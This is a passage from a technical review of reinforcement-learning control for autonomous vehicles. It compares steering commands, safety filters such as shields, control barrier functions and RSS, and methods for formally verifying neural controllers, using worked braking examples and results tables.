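With the γ of 0.98 used in training, the last deduction is 5,000 R_max d. Two discounted returns can differ by at most 100 R_max, so the bound is uninformative unless d is below 0.02. The simulated and real camera maps would have to be almost indistinguishable, because at d = 0.02 even the best possible classifier could classify a map correctly as simulated or real only 51% of the time.

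The assumption about the reward is also doubtful. Huang and colleagues include a collision indicator among the reward's smooth components, but an indicator jumps from 0 to 1 when the car moves the last millimetre into an obstacle, and no finite L_r can bound that jump. The first deduction also counts only the immediate effect of each wrong command, although the car then continues from a different position. The formula usefully lists where performance can be lost, but it does not guarantee that the van will drive safely.

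### Angle, rate or trajectory

These projects differ most in what they ask the network to output.

| Output | Example | Left to conventional software | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering angle and acceleration | Maramotti and colleagues | turning the wheels to the angle | the angle can jump |
| Steering rate and acceleration | the parking-lot controller | integrating the rate | small errors accumulate |
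| Curvature and speed | Huang and colleagues | steering angle, throttle and brakes | the vehicle may lag behind the command |
| Four-second trajectory | Steinecker and colleagues | following the trajectory | needs a second controller that fits the car |
| Cruise-control settings | Jang and colleagues | everything except the choice of speed and gap | no steering |

A steering angle is the most direct command, but it permits large jumps between steps. Maramotti and colleagues allowed values from −0.2 to 0.2. If these are radians, moving from one end of this range to the other in one 100-millisecond step would require a steering rate of 4 rad/s, eight times the limit Steinecker and colleagues set for their vehicle.

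A network that outputs a limited steering rate cannot cause such jumps, but a constant error in its output accumulates in the steering angle. An error of 0.01 rad/s adds up to 0.05 rad, or about 3 degrees, in five seconds, while an error of 0.01 rad in a commanded steering angle remains 0.01 rad. The network therefore has to receive the measured steering angle and correct for the drift.

With a trajectory, a person can see the planned path and other software can check it for collisions before the car drives it. A trajectory also allows the virtual car to wait and catch up, which a single command doesn't, because it contains no next step to skip to. However, the system is more complicated, and the real car runs 0.1 to 0.2 seconds behind the virtual one.

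### Classical or learned control of the actuators

Delay can also make a classical controller at the lowest level oscillate. By the same stability calculation, the alignment law with gains of 1.5 and 1.0 would oscillate on a car with the delay and gradual response from Lin and colleagues' study. Steinecker and colleagues' vehicle evidently responded faster. An engineer can find this problem on paper and fix it by changing the two gains, for example to 0.5 for position and 1.5 for speed, which would let the slower car settle. For a network that commands the actuators directly, the usual remedy is instead to measure the car's response, put it into the simulator and train again.

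Separating the policy from the speed controller also makes the policy easier to move to another vehicle. Huang and colleagues set the van's speed controller in about 10 minutes of tests on a straight road and left the policy unchanged. Maramotti and colleagues had to record a human driver and train two networks for a single car.

The argument for learning the lowest level of control is that using a separate controller can reduce performance. In Huang and colleagues' simulation with the perfect map, the success rate fell from 57% to 37% when the only change was to curvature and speed commands. They attribute the drop mainly to the speed controller's lag and to errors in sharp turns. Each rate comes from 30 episodes, so part of the drop could be chance, but a loss of this kind is plausible. A policy can brake earlier if it has learned in training how late the brakes respond. Lin and colleagues'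 second policy braked earlier in this way and came close to the optimum. A learned controller may have a greater advantage near the limit of the tyres' grip, where the virtual car and the real one no longer move alike.

Training can also prepare one policy for many vehicles. In 2026, for example, self-play policies trained with varying steering and acceleration gains that were hidden from the network. For ordinary driving on dry roads, though, the road tests support using classical control for the actuators. A classical controller tracked a learned path to within centimetres at 40 km/h, and no experiment covered here showed a learned controller doing better on the same car.

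## Overriding unsafe commands: safety filters, 2016 to 2026

A penalty in the reward can't rule out dangerous commands, so engineers often put a safety filter between the policy and the actuators. The filter checks each command against a model of the car and its surroundings, passes on the safe ones and replaces the rest. It works the same way whatever network produced the command, so engineers can analyse it without proving anything about the network.

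### A weighted average, 2016

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Safety Based Control for Autonomous Driving*, an early paper from Tsinghua University, blended a learned policy's commands with those of hand-designed controllers instead of overriding them. The team trained a DDPG policy for about 13 hours to drive alone in TORCS, then added two conventional controllers. One steered the car back towards the centre of the track. The other used an artificial potential field, which treats every nearby car as if it pushed the controlled car away with a force proportional to 1/d^1.5 at distance d. The final command was a weighted sum, with 40% from the policy and 30% from each of the other two.

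In a weighted sum, the policy's command can outweigh the safety controller's. Suppose the policy outputs full throttle (a command of 1) while another car is directly ahead, and the path controller outputs no acceleration. With the published settings, the potential field's command at a gap of d metres is −10/d^1.5, so the total is 0.4 − 3/d^1.5. This total is positive, meaning the car is still told to accelerate, until the gap shrinks to 3.8 metres. That distance is the same at any speed because the force depends only on distance, but a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop even when braking at 8 m/s². The team showed the commands in four typical situations but did not count collisions.

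### Shields: blocking listed actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a filter, called a shield, that can block a learned policy's unsafe actions. The shield works with a finite list of states and actions. The designer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the car never enters an occupied cell". A program then computes which actions to block in each state.

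For example, suppose a car moves along a row of cells at 0 to 3 cells per step, and its speed can change by at most 1 per step. The program works backwards from collisions:

1. It marks every state in which all actions cause an immediate collision. One of these is speed 2 with no free cell ahead, because the car can only slow to 1.
2. It marks every state in which each action causes a collision or leads to a marked state. Speed 3 with two free cells is such a state. The car can slow only to 2, which brings it right up to the obstacle at speed 2.
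3. It repeats the second step until it finds no new states.

The shield then blocks every action that causes a collision or leads to a marked state. At speed 2 with two free cells, the car has to slow to 1, because holding its speed would make a collision unavoidable in the next step. If other road users can move, the program checks every move they could make and uses the worst case.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) distinguishes three ways a shield can intervene. Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Replacement swaps an unsafe choice for some safe action, and projection swaps it for the safe action closest to the policy's choice.

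The main difficulty in computing a shield is the number of states it must cover. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) computed a shield for two cars approaching a junction. He rounded positions to 2 metres and speeds to 1 m/s, which still left about 1.1 million combinations. Software is also scarce. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names TEMPEST as the only available program for computing shields in environments that involve chance, and connects it to Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning software.

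### Control barrier functions: the smallest correction

Acceleration and steering rate are continuous, so a filter can adjust them directly instead of choosing from a list of commands. One such filter uses a control barrier function, h, a number computed from the state that is positive or zero when the state is safe. The filter limits how quickly h may fall and chooses the command closest to the policy's that respects this limit. It usually finds this command by solving a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that minimises a squared difference subject to linear constraints (Xu and Alrifaee, *Beyond Safety Filtering*, 2026).

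Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at v = 3 m/s and can brake at up to b = 1.2 m/s², the limit of the parking-lot controller. If the obstacle is x metres ahead, a suitable barrier function is

h = x − v² / (2b),

the distance that would remain if the car braked fully from now on. At x = 6 m, the stopping distance is 9 / 2.4 = 3.75 m, so h = 2.25 m.

The filter requires dh/dt ≥ −κh. With a barrier rate κ of 1 per second, h may currently fall by at most 2.25 m/s. As h gets smaller, the permitted rate of fall shrinks with it, so h never drops below zero. With acceleration a, the car's distance changes at the rate −v and its stopping distance at the rate va/b, so

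dh/dt = −v − va/b = −3 − 2.5a.

The requirement −3 − 2.5a ≥ −2.25 gives a ≤ −0.3 m/s². The filter therefore replaces a policy command of +0.5 m/s² with gentle braking at 0.3 m/s², but leaves a command of −0.8 m/s² unchanged because it already meets the limit.

Now suppose the obstacle is 5.5 m away, but the car's software overestimates the distance by half a metre. The true h is 1.75 m and the correct limit is −0.5 m/s², but the filter still allows −0.3 m/s². If the error persists and the policy keeps commanding acceleration, the car is still travelling at 2 m/s after 1.5 seconds and can no longer stop in time by braking at 1.2 m/s². It hits the obstacle about a second later at roughly 0.9 m/s, although every command satisfied the filter's condition.

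An engineer who knows that the error never exceeds 0.5 m can subtract 0.5 m from every measured distance. This restores the guarantee, but when the measurement is correct, the car brakes at 0.5 m/s² although 0.3 m/s² would have been enough.

Using the plain distance x as h would not work in this calculation, because its rate of change, −v, doesn't contain the command. Xu and Alrifaee handle such distances by including the second derivative, which contains acceleration and steering rate.

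### Checking that a safe stop stays possible

A filter can also simulate a command's outcome before allowing it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that simulates the policy's command for one step, then a fallback controller for a fixed time. If the simulated vehicle reaches a state known to be safe, such as standing still, the filter allows the command. Otherwise it applies the fallback immediately.

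In the braking example, suppose the policy commands +0.5 m/s² and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. The car would travel 0.30 m during the step and reach 3.05 m/s, then need another 3.88 m to stop, for a total of 4.18 m. Because the obstacle is 6 m away, the filter allows the command that the barrier function blocked. The filter intervenes only when the obstacle is less than 4.18 m away, and then it brakes at the full 1.2 m/s², whereas the barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently.

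In the parking-lot simulator, such a filter could prevent every collision except those that were unavoidable from the start, if it searched enough steering sequences for a way to stop. On a motorway, however, a stopped car is not safe, because another car may be approaching from behind.

### A safe distance to the car in front

When the obstacle is another moving car, a filter needs an assumption about how hard that car may brake. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose a set of such assumptions called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). For two cars driving in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

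d = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)).

v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the front car brakes at up to b_max. The rear car may accelerate at up to a_acc during the response time, then brakes at b_min or harder. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car could travel before it stops, and the last term is the shortest distance in which the front car could stop.

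With both cars at 20 m/s, a response time of 0.5 s, a_acc = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m. If the front car is stationary and the response time is zero, the formula reduces to v²/(2b), the stopping distance in the barrier function above.

If the gap becomes too short, the rear car must carry out what RSS calls the proper response. Within the response time, it must start braking at b_min or harder, and it must continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that it never hits the front car is by induction. Each dangerous situation begins when the gap has only just become too short, so the car still has room for the full response and ends up either stopped or with a safe gap. With several cars nearby, the filter calculates an acceleration limit for each one and applies the lowest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023)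 formally verified the safe distances for cars driving in the same direction and for cars approaching each other.

The parameters determine how cautious the car has to be. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops in 20 m instead of 25, and the gap in the example could be 5 m too short. Setting b_max to infinity would allow for any braking by treating every car ahead as if it stood still, but the gap would grow to 65 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that such defensive driving would disrupt traffic, and they want regulators to set the parameter values.

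RSS also doesn't guarantee that the automated car will avoid every accident, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from driving into it. RSS is meant only to ensure that the car never causes one. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) adds that the proper responses can make the ride less comfortable and use more fuel.

### What the guarantee assumes

All these filters need a model of how the car moves. If ice limits braking to 0.9 m/s² in the worked example, the stopping distance grows from 3.75 m to 5 m, and the correct acceleration limit drops from −0.3 to −0.6 m/s². Brakes that respond late have a similar effect.

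Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) try to relax this assumption in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They estimate the probability of each outcome of an action from samples, then compute a shield for the worst probabilities consistent with the data. They prove that the shield allows exactly the policies that are safe in this worst case. The safety guarantee therefore holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99%, rather than with certainty. In their experiments, shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact sometimes violated the safety requirement.

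*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand et al., 2025) addresses properties, such as friction, that can change between episodes. Its filter re-estimates the dynamics from recent motion and widens its safety margin according to its prediction errors. The paper bounds only the average rate of safety violations, so occasional crashes remain possible.

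The second assumption is a limit on the error in the state estimate, such as the half metre in the worked example. Filters also assume limits on what other people do. The car in the example needs 2.5 seconds and 3.75 m to stop. If the obstacle is a pedestrian walking towards the car at 1.4 m/s, the pedestrian covers 3.5 m in that time, so a distance of 6 m is already too short, even though h is 2.25 m. If the designer corrects the rate of change of h for the pedestrian's motion but leaves h unchanged, the filter can still fail, because once h drops below 1.4 m the condition requires braking harder than the car's limit of 1.2 m/s².

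A guarantee therefore also requires that a feasible correction always exists. One does in the original example, because h includes the stopping distance and full braking satisfies the condition whenever h is at least zero. This is harder to ensure with several obstacles. Cano Córdoba notes that one pedestrian might force a car to accelerate while another forces it to brake, although this never happened in his tests. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists infeasible corrections among the open problems for barrier-function filters, along with deadlock, in which the filter keeps the vehicle safe but stuck.

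### Shields that allow for late observations

Sensing and computation take time, so a filter always works with slightly old information. Cano Córdoba computed shields that allow for a known delay. For each observation, his method computes every state the system could have reached since, given the car's own recent commands and any possible behaviour by others. The shield permits only actions that are safe in all these states. In his pedestrian model, a person can move 1 m per half-second step, so after a delay of three steps they could be 3 m from the observed position.

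He measured the drawbacks of shielding in a simple grid world where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it. The table's first two rows are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps, with a shield that masks unsafe actions. The last row gives the time needed to compute a shield for the road junction.

| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures collected | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
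| Interventions by the shield | 117 | 150 | 160 | 182 |
| Time to compute the junction shield | 1.5 s | 13 s | 48 s | 167 s |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collected 40% fewer treasures, because the shield had to keep it further from the child's last observed position. Computing the junction shield took more than 100 times as long with a delay as without one, but the computation happens before driving.

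Cano Córdoba then tested the approach in CARLA, at the junction and at a pedestrian crossing. He used CARLA's built-in driver, modified to drive recklessly, so the tests involved no learned policy. The shield braked earlier when delays were longer. No collision occurred in any scenario, but the car occasionally entered a state for which the shield had no safe action, because its model rounds positions and speeds. To guard against such errors, he had overestimated the car's acceleration and underestimated its braking power, which also makes the shield more cautious.

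### A shield for valet parking

Planning for the worst possible pedestrian can make a car barely usable in a busy car park. For a simulated valet-parking system with a learned controller, Cano Córdoba therefore used a probabilistic shield. It allows an action if

P(avoiding a collision after the action) ≥ λ · P(avoiding a collision after the best action),

where both probabilities assume the best possible driving afterwards. With λ = 0.6 and a best action that avoids a collision with probability 0.75, the shield allows any action with a probability of at least 0.45. A higher λ makes it stricter.

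He built the car's part of the model from repeated tests of a detailed vehicle simulation. The pedestrians moved at random, with children the most erratic and older people the least. The shield could change the throttle and brake but not the steering. He compared the shield with an automatic emergency brake that reacts to the expected time to collision, using 20 trials of 20 seconds each, with the pedestrians arranged at random in each trial.

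| Average | Emergency brake only | Shield only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to pedestrian | 4.20 m | 4.07 m | 3.95 m |
| Time with emergency brake active | 19% | – | 8% |
| Use of brake pedal (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Jerk (change in acceleration) | 1.00 m/s³ | 0.65 m/s³ | 0.93 m/s³ |
| Distance to goal | 13.2 m | 12.8 m | 14.2 m |

Adding the shield more than halved the time the emergency brake was active, a difference too large to be chance. The smoother ride with the shield alone is less certain, because jerk varied too much between runs for a sample of 20 to confirm it. With both systems active, the car used the brake most and stayed furthest from its goal, so combining filters can add caution without an obvious benefit. The thesis reports no collision counts for these tests, so they are evidence of comfort and efficiency rather than safety.

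The threshold λ also applies to each decision separately, so it does not limit the overall risk. With λ = 0.9, the shield can allow an action that has a 10% chance of causing a collision and otherwise returns the car to the same state. A policy that takes this action 20 times in a row has only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of avoiding a collision. Cano Córdoba proves with a similar example that the overall risk can come arbitrarily close to 100% even when λ is high.

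### Whether filters cost performance

Many researchers expect a filter to make a policy worse at its task, partly because filters can be too cautious. Every allowance for delay, measurement error or other people's behaviour blocks some commands that would have been safe, as happened with the treasure-collecting robot.

The other reason is how the policy and the filter interact. If engineers add a filter to a policy that trained without one, the policy may keep issuing the same unsafe command. The filter overrides it, the car moves slightly away from the limit, and the policy issues the command again. Engineers call this chattering. Jin and colleagues point out that a filter that intervenes only at the last moment can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe region or trap it short of its goal. Their shield, which they tested only in grid worlds, checks several steps ahead and, when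 it predicts a problem, uses a model to find the best route made up of safe actions.

Oh and colleagues argue that safety filters need not reduce performance. They consider a perfect filter, which leaves a command unchanged if the system can stay safe forever afterwards and replaces it with a safe one otherwise. They prove that an optimal policy trained and used with this filter earns as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the safety requirement.

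The filter lets only safe commands through, so no filtered policy can earn a higher return than the best safe policy. The best safe policy still earns its full return under the filter, because it outputs only safe commands and the filter leaves those unchanged. The best return achievable with the filter therefore equals the best return a safe policy can achieve without it. Training algorithms that would find the best policy in an ordinary environment also find it in the filtered one, because the filter acts as part of the environment.

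The proof has several conditions:

- The filter blocks nothing that is safe.
- Every training episode starts in a state from which the system can stay safe.
- The dynamics, the reward and the filter don't change over time.
- Rewards are bounded.

The first condition is the hardest to meet. The barrier function in the worked example fails it because it blocks +0.5 m/s² at 6 m even though the car could still stop. A higher barrier rate would permit the command, but the car would then have to brake harder later. Any margin for measurement error also makes a filter imperfect. The parking-lot simulator would fail the condition on starting states, since it may place the car where a collision is already unavoidable. The result concerns only the best policy, not how much training is needed to find one.

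Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments, using a small robot with two separately driven wheels. In one task the robot drove to a goal between pillars, and in the other it circled as fast as possible inside a square wall. Training with a filter that simulated a safe stop produced no violations in five runs per task. A second filter, which needed less computation and relied on a neural network's estimate of whether a state was safe, allowed some violations but fewer than occurred without a filter. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those trained without one.

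On the circling task, the policy with the safe-stop filter learned faster and reached a higher return, probably because it spent less of its training hitting the wall. This fits the 2017 work on shielding, in which most of the shielded policies also learned better. So the evidence favours using the filter during training rather than adding it afterwards, provided it isn't much stricter than necessary. The tests don't include a full-size car or traffic.

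### Barrier functions in the reward

A policy trained with a filter may come to depend on it. In Oh and colleagues' setup, an unsafe request earns the same reward as the command that replaces it, so training does not discourage unsafe requests. If the filter later fails or uses an incorrect distance, the policy may drive dangerously.

Xu and Alrifaee instead put the barrier function into the reward. They insert the policy's command into the barrier condition and penalise it in proportion to the violation, up to a cap. In the braking example, the violation is the amount by which dh/dt + κh falls below zero. That sum is −2.0 for a command of +0.5 m/s², −0.75 for zero acceleration, and exactly zero for −0.3 m/s². The policy therefore gets feedback on each command before anything goes wrong, whereas a penalty based on distance alone would be the same for all three commands at that moment.

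In one study, researchers trained policies with PPO for small simulated vehicles, with a top speed of 1 m/s, at a four-way junction. They compared their own reward with one that penalises short distances and one that penalises a short time to collision. The score for a 60-second test was the number of vehicles that got through minus the number of collisions, with a small deduction for rough driving. They also calculated how strongly a barrier-function filter would have corrected each policy, but did not apply the corrections.

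| Safety term in the reward | Average score over all settings | Best score | Filter correction for the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | 7.2 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The averages depend partly on which settings Xu and Alrifaee chose to try. With the best settings, the barrier function did only modestly better than time to collision. Its low need for correction is also less surprising because training penalised violations of the same condition that the test measured. Still, a policy that needs a correction of 10% relies far more on its filter than one that needs 1.3%.

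The barrier reward does not replace the filter, because it is still only a penalty. Xu and Alrifaee left the filter out partly because its optimisation problem is hard to solve when many vehicles interact at once, as at a crowded junction. A rare unsafe command would also do the most damage there. They did not test a policy trained with the barrier reward and then run with the filter on.

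## Proving a neural controller safe before it drives, 2018 to 2026

A safety filter checks each command while the car is driving. Engineers can also analyse a trained network beforehand and try to prove that the car will never reach an unsafe state from any starting state in a chosen set. Simulation can't prove this because it can't test every starting state. The 10,000 test tasks for the parking-lot controller gave a precise collision rate, but they covered only 10,000 of infinitely many possible starting states.

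### Reachable sets

The reachable set contains every state that a system can get into from a given set of starting states. Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, present an early method for neural controllers, which most later tools follow in outline:

1. Bound the commands that the network can output for the current set of states.
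2. Put those states and commands through the vehicle model to get the set of states at the next step.
3. Check whether this set contains an unsafe state.
4. Repeat until the end of the chosen period.

For most nonlinear systems, nobody can compute the exact reachable set, so the tools compute an over-approximation, a larger set that contains every state the car can reach. If this set contains no unsafe state, the car is safe. But it may contain an unsafe state that the car can never reach, in which case the analysis proves neither that the car is safe nor that it is unsafe.

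### A controller with one neuron

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at a speed v between 2 and 3 m/s, from a distance x between 4 and 6 m. Its controller is a single neuron that sets the braking to

b = ReLU(0.5v − 0.2x)

and holds it for one second. The value in brackets lies between 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.2 and 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.7. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the car brakes at between 0 and 0.7 m/s².

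The simplest way to continue is to treat speed and braking as independent. The lowest speed after one second is then calculated as 2 − 0.7 = 1.3 m/s, and the highest as 3 − 0 = 3.0 m/s. Neither speed can occur, because a car at 2 m/s brakes at no more than 0.2 m/s² and one at 3 m/s brakes at no less than 0.3 m/s². The true range is 1.8 to 2.7 m/s. The speed therefore always drops below 2.8 m/s, but an engineer using this method could not prove it.

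The table continues the calculation for another second. A negative distance means that the car has hit the obstacle.

| | True range | Speed, distance and braking treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed after 1 s | 1.8 to 2.7 m/s | 1.3 to 3.0 m/s |
| Distance after 1 s | 1.35 to 4.0 m | 1.0 to 4.35 m |
| Speed after 2 s | 1.3 to 2.0 m/s | 0 to 3.0 m/s |
| Distance after 2 s | −0.5 to 2.1 m | −2.0 to 3.7 m |

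The computed speed range is 1.9 times as wide as the true one after one second and 4.5 times as wide after two. A car that starts 4 m from the obstacle at 3 m/s does hit it, so the collision is real in this case, but readers can't tell that from the right-hand column alone.

Over many steps, the slack can make the result useless even for a very good controller. Suppose a cruise control corrects half of its speed error every second, and the error starts between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s. Each one-second step halves the true range. If the calculation treats the error and the correction as independent, each step multiplies the computed range by 1.5. After ten steps, the true range is 0.001 m/s wide and the computed one is 58 m/s wide. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), errors of this kind were frequent in early tools.

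One remedy is to cut the starting set into pieces and analyse each separately. If the one-neuron car starts 4.5 to 5.5 m from the obstacle at 2.0 to 2.5 m/s, it is always at least 0.34 m away after two seconds. The simple calculation gives a lower bound of −0.46 m, which does not rule out a collision. Cutting the starting set into 16 equal pieces raises the bound to 0.11 m, which proves that the car is safe for those two seconds. However, the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of state variables. At ten pieces per variable, two variables require 100 pieces and five require 100,000.

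### Keeping track of dependencies

The other remedy is to keep the link between speed and braking. In the example, the braking always lies between 0.5v − 0.2x and 0.78(0.5v − 0.2x) + 0.16. If these formulas replace the constant limits of 0 and 0.7, the next speed lies between 1.69 and 2.7 m/s, close to the true range.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains a widely used tool that carries such linear bounds through all the layers of a network. The tool can treat the network, the vehicle model and the safety condition as one formula, and it tries to prove that the formula's value is positive for every state in a region. If the bounds are too loose to prove this, it splits the region and tries again, processing tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics card.

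A verification tool can also prove safety without a time limit. An engineer chooses a function, such as the barrier function of a safety filter, and the tool checks that the network's commands satisfy the barrier condition everywhere in a region. The tool then doesn't have to follow the car step by step. Finding a suitable function is difficult, and researchers often train a second network to represent it.

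Even with tight bounds on the network, step-by-step analysis has to track how the car's present state depends on its starting state. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *POLAR-Express* on a network for adaptive cruise control. When they combined alpha-beta-CROWN with a separate tool for the vehicle model and passed only ranges between the two, the result was still inconclusive after 30 minutes. Their own tool, which keeps the dependencies, completed the proof in under 3 seconds.

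### Three methods compared

*Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) encloses the reachable set in an ellipsoid or a polytope (a shape with flat sides) and uses convex optimisation to find the smallest one. It covers only linear vehicle models, so it can't directly handle the kinematic bicycle model, which is nonlinear.

POLAR-Express describes each later state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a small interval for the error. The third method, from *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022), uses polynomial zonotopes, which are sets with curved boundaries. It replaces each neuron with a quadratic function and adds an interval that covers the difference between the two.

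The table gives examples from the three papers, with a dash for figures that they don't provide.

| Method | System | State variables | Hidden layers | Horizon | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-SDP | point mass on a line | 2 | 10 and 5 neurons | 6 steps (6 s) | – |
| Reach-SDP | quadrotor, linear model | 6 | 2 × 32 | 10 steps (1 s) | – |
| POLAR-Express | adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3 × 20 | 50 steps | 2.8 s |
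| POLAR-Express | spacecraft docking | 5 | 2 × 64 | 120 steps | 46 s |
| POLAR-Express | quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | – | 529 s |
| Polynomial zonotopes | adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3 × 20 | – | 2 s |
| Polynomial zonotopes | unicycle | 3 | 1 × 500 | – | 3 s |
| Polynomial zonotopes | aeroplane | 12 | 3 × 100 | – | 7 s |

These times don't establish which method is faster. Kochdumper and colleagues list 312 seconds for POLAR, the predecessor of POLAR-Express, on an adaptive cruise control network of this size. Wang and colleagues needed 4.5 seconds with what they describe as the same algorithm, so the settings, the computer or the starting set must have differed. Each group found its own method to be the best overall.

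All of these networks have at most a few hundred neurons and receive a handful of numbers describing the state. Controllers that read a sensor directly are much harder to verify.

### A racing car in a hallway

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tried to verify networks that steer a one-tenth-scale racing car from laser scanner (LiDAR) readings. The car drives with constant throttle, at up to 2.4 m/s, through hallways with right-angled turns. Ten times a second, the network receives the measured distances to the walls and outputs a steering angle of up to 15 degrees to either side. The team modelled the car with the kinematic bicycle model and calculated each laser ray's length from the car's position and the walls.

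The goal was to prove that the car stays at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to take one turn, from any starting position within a 20 cm range across the hallway. The networks were trained with DDPG and with TD3, a more stable variant that uses two critics. The reward penalized large steering angles, partly because smooth controllers are easier to verify.

The scanner produces 1,081 rays, but most of the networks received only 21. Verisig, the team's verification tool, completed the proof for 7 of the 12 networks with 21 rays. It had to split the 20 cm range into pieces of 0.5 or 0.2 cm, and each piece took between one and two and a half hours. The whole range therefore took roughly 40 to 115 hours of processor time per network, although many pieces could run in parallel. For one network with 41 rays, 2 of the 100 pieces were unfinished after 24 hours, and both attempts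 with 61 rays failed.

Most of the computing time went into the model of the car and the scanner, and only about a tenth went into the networks. If the car's position is slightly uncertain, a ray near a corner could hit either of two walls, and the tool has to follow both possibilities. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of rays.

Ivanov and colleagues then drove the physical car ten times with each 21-ray network in a hallway of the same dimensions. They first covered most of the reflective surfaces, then repeated the test with the surfaces uncovered. The table shows the total number of runs in which the car didn't hit a wall.

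| Networks | Reflective surfaces covered | Reflective surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Two of the verified networks, both trained with DDPG, were each run ten times in the uncovered hallway. One never got through, and the other got through twice. When a laser ray bounces off a shiny surface, the scanner registers empty space where there is a wall. The proofs were valid for the model, which did not include such reflections.

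In tests by Ivanov and colleagues with the surfaces covered, networks with a safety proof were safe in 91% of runs and those without one in 90%. These results don't support the paper's claim that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving in that setting. In the uncovered hallway, the training algorithm mattered far more than the proof. Networks trained with TD3 were safe in 54 of 60 runs, and those trained with DDPG in 22 of 60.

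The team reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five rays near the turn, but could not train a network to handle the missing rays. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) studies the same car and treats the reflections as adversarial noise.

### Uncertain state estimates

A safety proof can allow for sensor errors if engineers know how large the errors can be. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) assume that the controller receives the true state plus an error within fixed limits. Their method, RoVer-CoRe, works backwards from the collision states to find every state from which some sequence of permitted errors would make the controller crash within a given time. All other states are safe for that length of time.

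The program alpha-beta-CROWN first bounds the commands that a neural controller could give across all the estimates possible in a given true state. A second program then calculates, for each state on a grid, how close the vehicle would come to a collision if the controller gave the worst of these commands at every moment.

In one test, an aircraft taxis along a runway at 5 m/s and estimates its position and heading from camera images. The controller is a simple formula. The method proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the estimation errors remain within limits that cover 99.68% of those measured on test images. With limits that cover 99.7%, the controller was no longer safe. If the camera took ten images a second and the errors were independent, nearly half of 20-second runs would contain at least one error outside the proven limits. Such an error would not necessarily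 push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would no longer apply to that run.

The other test used a simulated lunar rover that drives at 1 m/s between obstacles. With its headlights off, its position error can grow by 10 cm per second in each direction. The rover had two controllers, a model predictive controller and a neural network trained to imitate it. For the model predictive controller, Lin, Pinto and Bansal also simulated 10,000 drives from each starting state with random errors. These simulations missed many of the unsafe states that the analysis found, because random errors rarely combine in the most harmful way.

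They also compared RoVer-CoRe with NNV 2.0, an established tool that follows sets of possible states step by step. Both analysed the same network, with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, near a single obstacle. The region that NNV 2.0 marked as possibly unsafe was 1.9 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's for a horizon of half a second, and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. NNV 2.0's overestimate grows with the horizon, as in the one-neuron example. RoVer-CoRe's weakness is its grid, which has a million points for the rover's three state variables and would have 10 billion for five.

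Fixed error limits also ignore that a real estimate is more accurate at some times than at others. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, therefore include the uncertainty calculated by a Kalman filter in the state. A car with three estimated variables then has nine, because the filter tracks the uncertainty in each variable and how their errors are related. This is too many to solve on a grid, so they trained a neural network to approximate the solution. In simulation, the resulting safety filters prevented nearly all the collisions that occurred when a safety filter treated the estimate as exact.

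Paudel and Borquez's guarantee applies to each instant separately. A car that is safe with 99% probability at each of 100 instants could at worst violate the safety condition once in every run, at an instant that varies from run to run. They describe a guarantee for the whole run as a stronger goal, which they did not reach.

### What the parking-lot network would require

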